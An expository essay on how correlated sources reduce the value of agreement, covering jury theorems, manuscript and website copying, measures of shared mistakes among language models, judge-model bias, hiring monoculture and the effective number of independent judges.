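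A court might convict only if the probability of guilt exceeds 95%. Multiplying even odds by 9 gives a probability of 90%, so a court that started from even odds could never convict on this evidence, even if ten million jurors voted unanimously. It could convict if there were already strong grounds for suspicion, since prior odds of 3 to 1 would become 27 to 1, or 96%. Unanimity also matters little, because a vote of seven to two multiplies the odds by about 8, nearly as much as a vote of nine to none.

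Shared evidence sets the limit on what a group can know, so new evidence can raise that limit. If each juror had seen the crime from a different angle and brought a separate item of evidence, Condorcet's theorem could apply. Dietrich and List think this is rare in real juries, partly because most legal systems forbid jurors to use anything they did not learn in court. Language models that learned from much the same text may face a similar limit.

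### What has to be held fixed

Jurors' votes can have common causes other than evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, suggest that sunny weather might make a whole jury more lenient. Even an observer who knew whether the defendant was guilty would then think a juror more likely to acquit after learning that another juror had. Dietrich and Spiekermann distinguish four notions of independence, according to what such an observer holds fixed.

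| Notion of independence | What is held fixed | When it holds, if no opinion influences another |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Nothing | There are no common causes |
| State-conditional | The true answer | The true answer is the only common cause |
| Common-cause-conditional | All common causes | Always |
| Problem-conditional | All common causes and the true answer | Unless the true answer itself results from separate influences on different opinions |

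State-conditional independence, the usual sense of conditional independence, means that sources' judgements are independent once the true answer is fixed. Condorcet's theorem needs this kind of independence. Unconditional independence is rare among competent sources, because the truth usually influences all of them. Dietrich and Spiekermann give a plausible exception. Two suspected spies will hold a secret meeting if and only if both leave home at noon. Two agents watch one suspect each, and each predicts a meeting if that suspect leaves and no meeting otherwise. The predictions are independent as long as the suspects' movements are, but they become dependent once the true answer is fixed. If there is no meeting but the first agent predicted one, the first suspect must have left home, so the second stayed in and the second agent predicted no meeting.

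Holding every common cause of people's opinions fixed can still leave out the true answer. Suppose jurors in a poisoning case know that the defendant bought cyanide. The purchase influences their opinions, and it also made the murder easier to commit, so it is a cause of the guilt they are judging. Once the purchase is fixed, the jurors' opinions are independent of one another, but whether those opinions are correct still depends on a single unknown fact, which is whether the defendant is guilty. Problem-conditional independence fixes that fact too, because it holds fixed the whole "problem", meaning the true answer and all the circumstances in which people are trying to find it.

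A problem is hard if each voter is more likely to be wrong than right about it. For example, diagnosing a pregnancy is hard for a team of doctors when the test has given a rare false negative. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's simplest model, each voter is right with probability p on easy problems and 1 − p on hard ones, where p is above one half. As the group grows, the probability of a correct majority converges to the share of problems that are easy. Larger groups therefore do better if easy problems are more common than hard ones, and worse if hard ones are more common.

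This reassuring pattern depends on the symmetry between p and 1 − p. Suppose 60% of problems are easy and each voter is right on 90% of them, while on the hard problems each voter is right 40% of the time. A voter chosen at random is right 70% of the time overall. The majority of a very large group is right on nearly all the easy problems and almost none of the hard ones, so it is right only 60% of the time, less often than the single voter.

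### When unanimity is a warning

So far we have assumed that the observer knows what the sources share. In practice, as Pilditch and colleagues point out, an observer rarely knows the whole network through which a report has travelled, and can only suspect a common source.

This example shows how suspecting that sources share evidence affects the value of their agreement. Several sources answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 80% of the time. There is a 20% chance that they all report a single shared judgement. Otherwise they judge independently. For n sources, the probability that all are right is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.8^n, and the probability that all are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2^n. Dividing the first by the second gives the Bayes factor of a unanimous answer.

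| Sources that agree | Bayes factor if they are certainly independent | Bayes factor with a 20% chance of a shared draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 9.3 |
| 3 | 64 | 12.3 |
| 9 | 262,144 | 6.7 |
| Very many | No limit | Approaches 4 |

Agreement between two or three sources is good evidence, but agreement among nine is weaker evidence than agreement between two, because it is more likely to come from a single shared draw. Nine independent sources of this quality would all agree only about 13% of the time, whereas sources that share one draw always agree. The probability of a shared draw is 27% after two matching answers and 65% after nine. As the number of matching answers grows, this probability approaches 100%, and the evidence from their agreement falls to that of one witness.

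A single dissenter changes this. If eight sources agree and the ninth doesn't, they can't all have shared one draw, so the observer can treat them as independent. The dissent cancels one of the eight agreeing judgements, which leaves a factor of 4^7, or 16,384. The jump is this large because we assume that either all of the sources share a draw or none do. If eight could share one while the ninth judged alone, the dissent would be much less reassuring.

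Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same rise and fall in a model of police line-ups. Based on earlier experiments, they assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also assumed a small chance that the line-up is biased, for example because only the suspect fits the description. Every witness to a biased line-up has a 90% chance of choosing the suspect, guilty or not. If one line-up in a hundred is biased and the prior odds are even, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% probable. If only one in ten thousand is biased, confidence peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten provide less evidence than three. Since a biased line-up carries no information about guilt, confidence eventually falls back to 50%, rather than to the level one witness would give.

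Gunn and colleagues connect this result to a rule in the Talmud. The Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges and acquitted any defendant they all found guilty. In the line-up model, 23 unanimous witnesses would leave the probability of guilt barely above one half.

In Dietrich and List's jury, by contrast, another guilty vote never lowers the probability of guilt. Their observer already knows that the jurors share all their evidence, so unanimity reveals nothing new about how the votes are linked.

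### When repeating a test is better than varying it

In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann (2002) proved that positive results from two instruments do not always support a hypothesis more strongly than two positive results from one. This contradicts the variety-of-evidence thesis, accepted by many philosophers of science, that more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal.

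In their model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, whose reports are unrelated to the truth, and the scientist doesn't know which. In one example, each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and a randomiser gives a positive report 20% of the time. The hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%, and the effect that the instruments test for occurs 90% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10% if it is false. Two positive reports from one instrument raise the probability of the hypothesis to 80%, compared with 77% if the reports come from separate instruments.

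The single instrument does better because its second report is also evidence about the instrument. A randomiser that seldom gives positive reports is unlikely to give two in a row, so the probability that the instrument is reliable rises from 20% to 76%. With two instruments, the probability that each is reliable rises only to 46%. If r is the chance that an instrument is reliable and a is the chance that a randomiser gives a positive report, repeating the test with the same instrument is better only when (1 − r) × (1 − a) is greater than one half. This requires that the instrument is probably a randomiser and that a randomiser usually gives negative reports. If an instrument is at least as likely to be reliable as not, using a second instrument is always better.

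Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected to the assumption that an unreliable instrument guesses afresh each time. A faulty scale, for instance, usually errs in the same direction. If an unreliable instrument always gives the same report, whatever the truth, repeating its test adds nothing. In Bovens and Hartmann's example, a second report from the same instrument would leave the probability of the hypothesis at 65%, while a second report from a different instrument would still raise it to 77%. Claveau found that the thesis could then fail only when sources were partly independent and at least 82% likely to be unreliable.

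But *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, by Claveau and Grenier, later extended this model and found failures even with fairly trustworthy sources. These failures concern what scientists test rather than which instrument they use. Suppose an instrument is 75% likely to be reliable, and the hypothesis predicts two effects, each of which occurs a third of the time if the hypothesis is true and almost never if it is false. One positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 79%. If the instrument then also reports the other effect, the probability falls to 67%, because both effects seldom occur together even when the hypothesis is true, and an instrument that always reports "positive" becomes the more likely explanation. A second positive report of the first effect from the same instrument would have left the probability at 79%. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis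 is at best a rule of thumb with exceptions.

*Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that in both models an unreliable instrument provides no relevant information. Real instruments are often merely inaccurate, so it would be rash to rely on either model alone when choosing whether to repeat a test or vary it.

### When conferring helps

Conferring can also make a report more valuable. In *Integrating dependent evidence*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2018) consider two experts, Bailey and Campbell, who investigate whether sabotage caused a plane crash. Before either reports, sabotage is as likely as not, and each expert working alone is wrong 20% of the time. In one version, Bailey sees Campbell's report before writing her own. Pilditch and colleagues assume that this lowers her error rate to 10% when Campbell is right and raises it to 40% when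 Campbell is wrong.

Given only Bailey's report of sabotage, the probability of sabotage is 84% if she had seen Campbell's report and 80% if she hadn't. If the observer then learns that Campbell reported no sabotage, the probability falls to 60% if Bailey had seen that report and 50% if she hadn't. Bailey would seldom contradict a correct report that she had read, so her disagreement suggests that Campbell is wrong. Independence gives the higher probability only when the two experts agree, at 94% against 90%. In *Dependencies in evidential reports*, Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues (2020) give a general proof that conferring can provide more support when reports are incomplete or contradictory.

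The advantage comes from the assumed change in Bailey's error rate. Campbell is right 80% of the time, so Bailey's overall error rate falls from 20% to 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%. If a mistaken report from Campbell raised Bailey's error rate to 60% instead of 40%, the overall rate would be 20% again, and Bailey's report alone would be no more reliable than before. The 200 participants in the 2018 experiment gave median estimates of 15% and 36% for Bailey's two error rates, which imply an overall rate of 19.2%, only slightly below 20%.

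Bailey also needs more than a second vote. If she had only a yes-or-no impression that was right 80% of the time, and Campbell's report was equally reliable, the two would either agree or cancel out, and combining them could not raise her accuracy above 80%. To reach 84%, she must know when her own evidence is strong enough to overrule Campbell, or Campbell's report must lead her to check something she would otherwise have missed.

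## Measuring shared mistakes between two sources

Pilditch and colleagues could calculate how much evidence Bailey's and Campbell's reports provided because they had stipulated both experts' error rates. Someone assessing real sources usually has only a record of their answers, and has to infer from it how much one source depends on another. Shared mistakes are the best clue, because sources can agree on a right answer simply because it is true.

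### Mistakes as evidence of a common origin

Editors of ancient texts face the same problem. The author's manuscript has usually been lost, and the editor has to reconstruct it from later copies without knowing which copies descend from which. In a chapter of Roelli's *Handbook of Stemmatology* (2020), Paolo Chiesa explains that scholars in the nineteenth century worked out a rule of linking manuscripts by the errors they share. When several manuscripts contain the same error, one copyist probably made it and the later copies inherited it. A shared correct reading is no evidence of a link, because each copyist may have transcribed it accurately.

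Three main manuscripts preserve Seneca's *Apocolocyntosis*, a satire on the dead emperor Claudius. In one passage, Augustus deplores the murder of so many and such illustrious men. The manuscript in St Gallen has the correct Latin, "ac talibus", but those in London and Valenciennes both have the meaningless "actibus". Two copyists are unlikely to have made the same nonsensical error independently, so both manuscripts probably descend from a lost copy that contained it. When these two agree against the St Gallen manuscript, the editor should count one witness on each side, rather than two against one. Both also have the common word "nimium" ("a lot") where Seneca wrote the rare "mimum" ("mime"). Two copyists could easily have made that slip independently, so it doesn't show by itself that the manuscripts share a source.

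The University of Helsinki's *Error, indicative or significant*, an entry in an online lexicon of the field, adds that a useful error must also be hard to correct. A copyist working from two manuscripts could use each to correct the other's errors. Chiesa points out that the resulting copy might look like the best surviving witness but have no independent value. So although shared errors can reveal dependence, sources that share none may still be dependent.

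Websites also copy from one another, often without saying so. In *Integrating Conflicting Data*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) turned the editors' rule into a calculation. Let ε be the error rate of an independent website, n the number of false values that an item could have, and c the share of its items that a copier copies. Each item that two websites both list then changes the odds that one copies the other by one of three Bayes factors:

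- both give the same true value: 1 − c + c/(1 − ε)
- both give the same false value: 1 − c + cn/ε
- they give different values: 1 − c

For a test on online bookstores, Dong and colleagues set ε to 20%, c to 80% and n to 100. The factors are then 1.2 for a shared truth, about 400 for a shared mistake and 0.2 for a difference. One shared mistake is as strong a sign of copying as 33 shared truths. But the factor for a shared mistake depends heavily on how many mistakes are possible. It falls from 400 to about 12 on a multiple-choice question with three wrong options.

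The calculation requires knowing which values are true, which is usually what the observer wants to find out. Dong and colleagues therefore estimate who copies whom, discount the copies, take a vote on the true values and then estimate the copying again. In their illustration, five websites list the employers of five researchers, and two of the websites copy a third, which is often wrong. A simple majority vote gives the wrong employer for three researchers. At first, the method also gives an 87% probability of copying between two good websites, because they agree on three researchers. Once it has identified those three answers as true, the probability drops to 18%, while the probability for the real copiers stays above 95%. On the bookstore data, a majority vote gave the right authors for 71 of 100 books. Discounting copies raised this to 83, and also allowing for each store's accuracy and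 for near-matches between names raised it to 89.

*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that using shared mistakes to detect copying fails when websites copy from a good source, because there are few mistakes to trace. A similar calculation in *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) gives a 79% probability of independence for two websites that agreed on four true state capitals, but 0.004% for a pair that shared false ones.

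### Five measures of one record

Language models answer enough test questions for researchers to measure their shared mistakes directly. Suppose two models answer the same 100 four-option questions. Both are right on 70, only the first is right on 10, only the second is right on another 10, and both are wrong on the remaining 10. They choose the same wrong option on six of those 10. The table applies five common measures to these results.

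| Measure | Formula | Value here | Value if the models were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Same answer ÷ all questions | 76% | 65% |
| Phi | (p12 − p1p2) ÷ √(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2)) | 0.375 | 0 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | Same wrong answer ÷ both wrong | 60% | 33% |
| Error consistency | (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected), from right/wrong records | 0.375 | 0 |
| CAPA | The same formula, from the answers themselves | 0.31 | 0 |

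The last column assumes that all questions are equally hard and that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. In the formula for phi, p1 and p2 are the two models' error rates (here 20% each), and p12 is the share of questions on which both are wrong (10%). If the models erred independently, both would be wrong on 4% of questions.

Raw agreement, as we have seen, can make accurate models look dependent when they are not.

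Phi corrects for accuracy but understates the overlap in mistakes when sources have unequal error rates. Suppose one model is wrong on 5% of questions and another is wrong on the same 5% and on a further 15%. The second model never exposes a mistake by the first, yet phi is only 0.46, because it can reach 1 only when the two error rates are equal. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, therefore also divide phi by the highest value that the two error rates allow, which gives 1 in this case.

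*Beyond accuracy*, the study that compared image-recognition networks with people, introduced error consistency, which compares observed agreement with expected agreement. Observed agreement is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, here 80%. Expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach, 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Error consistency is the difference, 12 points, divided by the largest possible difference, 32 points, which gives 0.375. It equals phi whenever the two models are equally accurate. But if two models were wrong on the same 20 questions and chose different wrong options each time, both measures would be 1, even though comparing their answers would reveal a problem with all 20.

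Agreement when both are wrong does distinguish between wrong answers, but it ignores how often both models fail. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, and they give the same wrong answer on the only two questions they both miss. They score 100% on this measure, although each correctly answers 18 of the 20 questions the other gets wrong. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) avoid this by counting identical wrong answers as a share of all questions that at least one model gets wrong. That share is 5% for this pair (2 out of 38) and 20% for the pair in the table (6 out of 30).

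The baseline of one third for four-option questions can also mislead. Suppose two independent models, when wrong, each choose the same tempting option 60% of the time and each of the other two wrong options 20% of the time. They will match on 44% of their joint errors, not 33%. Models may also favour certain positions in the list of options. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right* (2026) therefore shuffles each model's wrong answers among the questions, which preserves how often the model picks each position but breaks any link with the other model's answers. Tieman and Markou estimate the baseline from how often other models choose the same wrong answer. This accounts for tempting options but hides any misconception that all the models share.

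Goel and colleagues designed CAPA, or chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, to correct for accuracy, to distinguish between wrong answers and to use the probabilities that a model gives to each option. For each question, they multiply the two models' probabilities for every option and add up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. The expected agreement is

ā1 × ā2 + (1 − ā1) × (1 − ā2) × average of 1/(k − 1)

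where ā1 and ā2 are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and k is the number of options in a question. If only the chosen answers are available, each counts as having a probability of 1. For the pair in the table, the observed agreement is then 76% and the expected agreement 65.3%, which gives 0.31.

Using probabilities makes sense when one model gives two options 49% and 51% and another gives them 51% and 49%, because the models choose different answers but hardly differ. It can also make CAPA understate the dependence between uncertain models. Take two identical copies of a model that assigns 70% to the answer it rates more likely on every yes-or-no question, and suppose that answer is right 80% of the time. If a developer always uses the more likely answer, the second copy adds no information, but CAPA is only 0.11 when calculated from the probabilities,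 compared with 1 when calculated from the chosen answers.

### Hard questions create correlation

None of these measures accounts for how hard each question is. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. Two judges are each wrong on 5% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, and within each half they err independently. Each is wrong on 27.5% of the whole test. Both are wrong on 0.25% of the easy questions and 25% of the hard ones, which is 12.6% of the whole test. If their errors were independent across the whole test, both would be wrong on 0.275 × 0.275, or 7.6%. Phi is therefore about 0.25, although neither judge has influenced the other and they have no training or method in common.

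This correlation is misleading as evidence that two models have the same peculiar flaws, since any two judges would show it. But the dependence is real for someone who has two matching answers and can't tell easy items from hard ones, because both judges are wrong on 12.6% of items rather than the 7.6% expected if their errors were independent. Difficulty is one of the common causes that Dietrich and Spiekermann would hold fixed, but an observer can do that only by recognising which items are hard.

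Correlated errors are also hard to interpret when the judgements are forecasts. A forecaster's error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Forecasters who answer the same question share its outcome, so their errors correlate even if their forecasts are unrelated. If half of the events happen, two forecasters who choose numbers at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, have an error correlation of 0.86. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. It concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise", but a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with anything from heavy dependence to very little.

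### How often language models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured shared mistakes on a much larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Two of their datasets contain models' answers to multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. One has the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, a public set of tests from Stanford University, and the other has those of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For the third dataset, they had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and labelled 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand.

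On HELM, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had chosen among the wrong options at random, they would have matched one third of the time. On the Hugging Face data, where most questions have ten options, the corresponding figures were 42% and about 13%. Average agreement was therefore roughly two fifths of the way from random choice to complete agreement on HELM, and one third of the way on the Hugging Face data. On HELM, 97.5% of pairs agreed more often than the random rate, and on the Hugging Face data every pair did.

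Some pairs were much closer to a single source. Two related models from Meta gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. For Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, the figure was 99.87%. These two models were both wrong on the same 22% or so of the questions, roughly 3,100, and gave different wrong answers on only about four. An editor who found so many shared errors in two manuscripts would be confident that they had a common ancestor, but Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

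Kim and colleagues then used regression to find out which pairs agree most in their mistakes. On the Hugging Face data, having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points to a pair's agreement when both models were wrong, and having the same base architecture added 7.6. Models of similar size also agreed more. On HELM, having the same developer added only 2.2 points. For the résumés, where they measured the correlation between the models' departures from the human ratings, the effect of a common developer was not statistically significant. (Two such departures contain the same human rating, so they share any error in it, much as forecast errors share an outcome.)

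More accurate models made more similar errors in all three datasets, even after the regression controlled for developer. On HELM, the regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different developers will agree on 60% of their joint errors. The prediction rises to 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, and falls to 52% if both are one standard deviation less accurate. Choosing two of the best models would therefore reduce independence more on HELM than choosing two from one company. On the Hugging Face data, accuracy and a shared developer had effects of similar size.

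Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, on two sets of questions and within individual subjects. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so Goel and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

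Faulty answer keys could explain part of the trend towards more similar errors among better models. Suppose the key is wrong for 4% of four-option questions, and two models err independently, spreading their errors evenly across the wrong options. If each model knows the answer to 70% of the questions, they agree on 41% of the questions where both are marked wrong. If each knows 95%, they agree on 90%, because most of their remaining "errors" are correct answers marked wrong. CAPA rises from 0.06 to 0.41, although the models are just as independent as before. The 4% is an assumption, but the trend is hard to interpret until someone has checked the questions that the best models all miss.

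### Effects on marking, training and hiring

When one model marks another, shared mistakes raise the score. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each developer or architecture as a judge and treated its answers as the answer key. Compared with its true score, a candidate gains a mark whenever it makes the same mistake as the judge and loses one whenever it is right where the judge is wrong. Suppose a judge is right on 80 questions out of 100 and a weaker candidate on 50. If the candidate is right on four of the judge's 20 errors and gives the same wrong answer as the judge on ten, its score is 50 − 4 + 10, or 56. If the two never chose the same wrong answer, it would be 46.

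In the experiment, every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer, and underrated more accurate ones. Such a judge makes models look closer in accuracy than they are, and could not identify a model better than itself.

Judge models more often decide for themselves whether a written answer is correct. Goel and colleagues studied nine judges, which marked the answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. They measured how similar each judge was to each model by having both answer the same questions in multiple-choice form. Judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, however,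 Llama was more accurate, at 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

Part of the correlation arises because accurate models deserve higher marks and also resemble accurate judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy of the marked models, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained and were statistically significant for all nine judges. They call this affinity bias, after the tendency of human recruiters to prefer candidates who resemble them. A judge that holds a false belief will mark the same belief as correct in any model's answer, so the bias can arise without favouritism. Using a judge from another company avoids the problem only to the extent that the judge makes different mistakes from the model it marks.

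Similarity also affects what one model can learn from another. In weak-to-strong training, a developer trains a larger model on answers from a smaller one. The larger model often becomes more accurate than its teacher, so researchers study the method as a way for people to train systems more capable than themselves. Goel and colleagues paired four small teachers with three larger students on 15 language tasks. The students started with an average accuracy of 75.1%, which was 4.1 points below that of their teachers, already trained on each task. Learning from these teachers raised the students' average by 7.4 points.

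Students gained less on tasks where they resembled their teacher more. The correlation was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 once Goel and colleagues controlled for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student, so most of the raw correlation should not be attributed to similarity. They also trained a second version of each student on the correct answers. Where this version was right and the teacher was wrong, the student trained by the teacher was right 72% of the time, so it was relying on its own abilities. Where the teacher was right and the second version was wrong, the student trained by the teacher was right 42% of the time, which suggests that it had learned something from the teacher that a teacher with all the same gaps could not have passed on.

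When firms use similar models to rank applicants, they can all reject the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the quarter of applicants they rank highest for the same kind of job. If 20 firms ranked people at random, an applicant's chance of getting no interview would be 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. If they all used one model, 75% of applicants would get none. When each firm used a language model drawn at random from a set of 20, about 20% got none. Some of them may have been unsuitable for the job, so not all of these rejections were necessarily mistakes.

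Another simulation let 30 firms hire one person each from 60 applicants. Firms did worst at hiring the best candidates when they all used one randomly chosen model. They did best with the latest model from each of five companies. These models were more alike than a random selection, but their accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity. Applicants who found work were more likely to get a job they wanted if all firms used one model, because the few applicants ranked highest received many offers and could choose among them. But applying to more firms helped applicants less when all firms used one model. Sending 30 applications instead of one made a job about seven times more likely when firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used the same model.

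### What newer studies confirm and qualify

The models in both studies are now out of date, but the most serious challenge to the studies' conclusions came from a new analysis of much the same data. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, which shares an author with Kim's study, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the HELM and Hugging Face answers and allowed for the difficulty of each question. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which the probability of a correct answer depends on the model's ability and the question's difficulty. After this adjustment, most of the correlation between the models' errors disappeared, and for some pairs it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

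This does not show that the models are independent. Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question counts as hard if most of the models get it wrong. If two models were identical, we could call every question they miss impossible and every other question trivial, and no correlation would remain to explain. Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible account of the questions can explain away any correlation. In practice, when they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed hardly correlated, but a correlation appeared as they added models from other companies, whose different answers showed that the questions were not hard for every model.

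The estimates also treated each answer option as a separate item. A wrong option that nearly every model chooses therefore counts as a difficult item, and a misconception common to all the models is attributed to the question. This correction is reasonable for testing whether two particular models are unusually close, but it is wrong for deciding whether to believe an answer on which both agree, because a universal misconception still makes them wrong together.

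Jo and colleagues conclude that the HELM data are not enough to tell whether the models depend on one another after accounting for difficulty. They did find such dependence among the Hugging Face models, which are more varied. Those models fell into two clusters, which corresponded to who had built them and how, rather than to the subjects they were good at.

Another way to separate the effect of a link between models from that of question difficulty is to compare different pairs of models on the same questions, which are equally hard for every pair. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with freely available weights, from five families, on five sets of true and false claims. They used probes, simple classifiers that try to tell from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. On the false claims, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for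 pairs from different families. The 0.10 gap supports the finding that related models share more mistakes. The remaining 0.26 is harder to interpret, because the mix of easy and hard items produced a similar correlation between two unconnected judges.

Tieman and Markou found further evidence of links between particular models. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well each pair's answers compressed together, since texts with similar structure compress to a smaller size than unrelated ones. They then compared these measurements with the models' mistakes on ten separate sets of test questions. On all ten, pairs that wrote more differently tended to share fewer wrong answers, after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average correlation was modest, at −0.22.

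In newer tests, too, models often choose the same wrong option. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, which the paper attributes to tempting wrong options. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right* provides weaker evidence. It compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, but one comparison had only 12 questions that both models got wrong, and its result was not statistically significant.

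*Would You Walk to the Car Wash* (2026), which tested everyday reasoning in 12 models, appears to contradict the trend with capability, but its measure of similarity does not correct for error rates. The five most similar pairs all came from a group of weaker models, and Claude Opus 4.7 appeared in all five of the least similar pairs. Similarity was the number of questions that both models failed divided by the number that at least one of them failed. On this measure, weaker models would look more alike even if every model erred independently. Two independent models that each fail 60% of questions would score 43%, while two that each fail 10% would score 5%.

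## How many independent judges a panel is worth

Phi describes one pair of sources, but a panel of nine judges contains 36 pairs. Anyone who relies on the panel wants a single figure for how much evidence it provides. This is usually the effective number of judges, the number of independent judges whose average would vary as much as the panel's.

### The variance of an average

Suppose k judges score a set of essays. Each judge's error varies from essay to essay with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of the summed errors is the sum of the k variances, plus a covariance of ρσ² for each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing the sum by k to get the average divides its variance by k²:

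variance of the average = (kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²) / k² = σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

The average of n independent judges has a variance of σ²/n. The two variances are equal when

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Independent judges have a ρ of 0, so n equals k. If the judges are completely dependent, ρ is 1 and n is 1. If they tend to err on different questions, ρ is negative and n is greater than k. Barnett's two students with complementary skills, who never make the same mistake, have a ρ of −0.2 and are worth 2.5 independent students.

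The variance of the average also equals ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/k. Adding judges shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged, so n cannot exceed 1/ρ when ρ is positive.

| Judges | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 32 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| No limit | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

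Nine judges whose errors correlate at 0.2 are therefore worth more than any number of judges whose errors correlate at 0.4.

Survey statisticians know the formula from Leslie Kish's 1965 work and need it because people interviewed in one neighbourhood tend to resemble one another. Clemen and Winkler (1985) applied the same idea to experts in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. They calculated how uncertain a decision-maker remains after consulting several equally correlated experts, and then how many independent experts would leave the same uncertainty, as Broomell and Budescu explain in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*. Clemen and Winkler called the resulting limits "remarkably low".

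### When some judges are more alike than others

Some pairs of real judges are more correlated than others. If the judges' errors have equal variance, the formula still gives the variance of the panel's average when ρ is the mean correlation over all pairs. For example, a panel might consist of three copies of one model and a fourth model that errs independently of them. Three of the six pairs have a correlation of 1 and three have a correlation of 0, so the mean is 0.5 and the panel is worth 1.6 judges. This effective number assumes that all members have equal weight, and someone who recognised the copies could make the panel worth two judges by giving the fourth model half the total weight.

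Another method uses the eigenvalues of the full table of correlations, which are k numbers that add up to k and describe how the panel's errors divide among separate patterns. Every eigenvalue is 1 if the judges err independently, while one is k and the rest are 0 if they all err together. Kohli divides k by the largest eigenvalue. For the three copies and the fourth model, the eigenvalues are 3, 1, 0 and 0, which gives 4/3, or 1.3. The result is never higher than that of the basic formula, and the two agree exactly when all the correlations are equal and positive.

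Some researchers use a different eigenvalue formula, the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It measures how many directions the errors spread in, rather than how much the average varies, and it can give a much higher number. With equal correlations it equals k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ²), so nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 count as about four instead of 2.2. Li and colleagues applied both formulas to the same right/wrong records of 32 models and got 2.0 to 2.2 with the basic formula and 3.5 to 4.4 with this one.

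*Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of 17 models that answer questions about images, reports 2.5 to 3.6 effective voters. In that study, the largest eigenvalue accounts for 51% to 63% of the variation in errors, so Kohli's formula would give only 1.6 to 2.0. Effective numbers are therefore comparable only if they come from the same formula.

### Errors common to every judge

Correlation measures whether errors rise and fall together, so it can't detect an error that never changes. For example, ten thermometers might all read two degrees too high, with small independent fluctuations. Their errors are uncorrelated, which gives an effective number of ten, but their average is still two degrees too high.

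Climate scientists met this problem when they combined models of the atmosphere and oceans. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, compared 24 models with observations of 35 quantities, such as temperature and rainfall, from 1979 to 1999. They first removed the pattern of error that the models had in common. Based on the remaining errors, the 24 models were worth about 7.5 independent ones by the spread-of-errors formula, or about nine by another method. With the common pattern left in, the spread-of-errors formula gave only three or four. Some of the models came from the same research centre or shared code, but dropping six of these near-duplicates raised the effective number by less than 10%. Pennell and Reichler warned that treating the models as independent could make climate predictions look more certain than they are.

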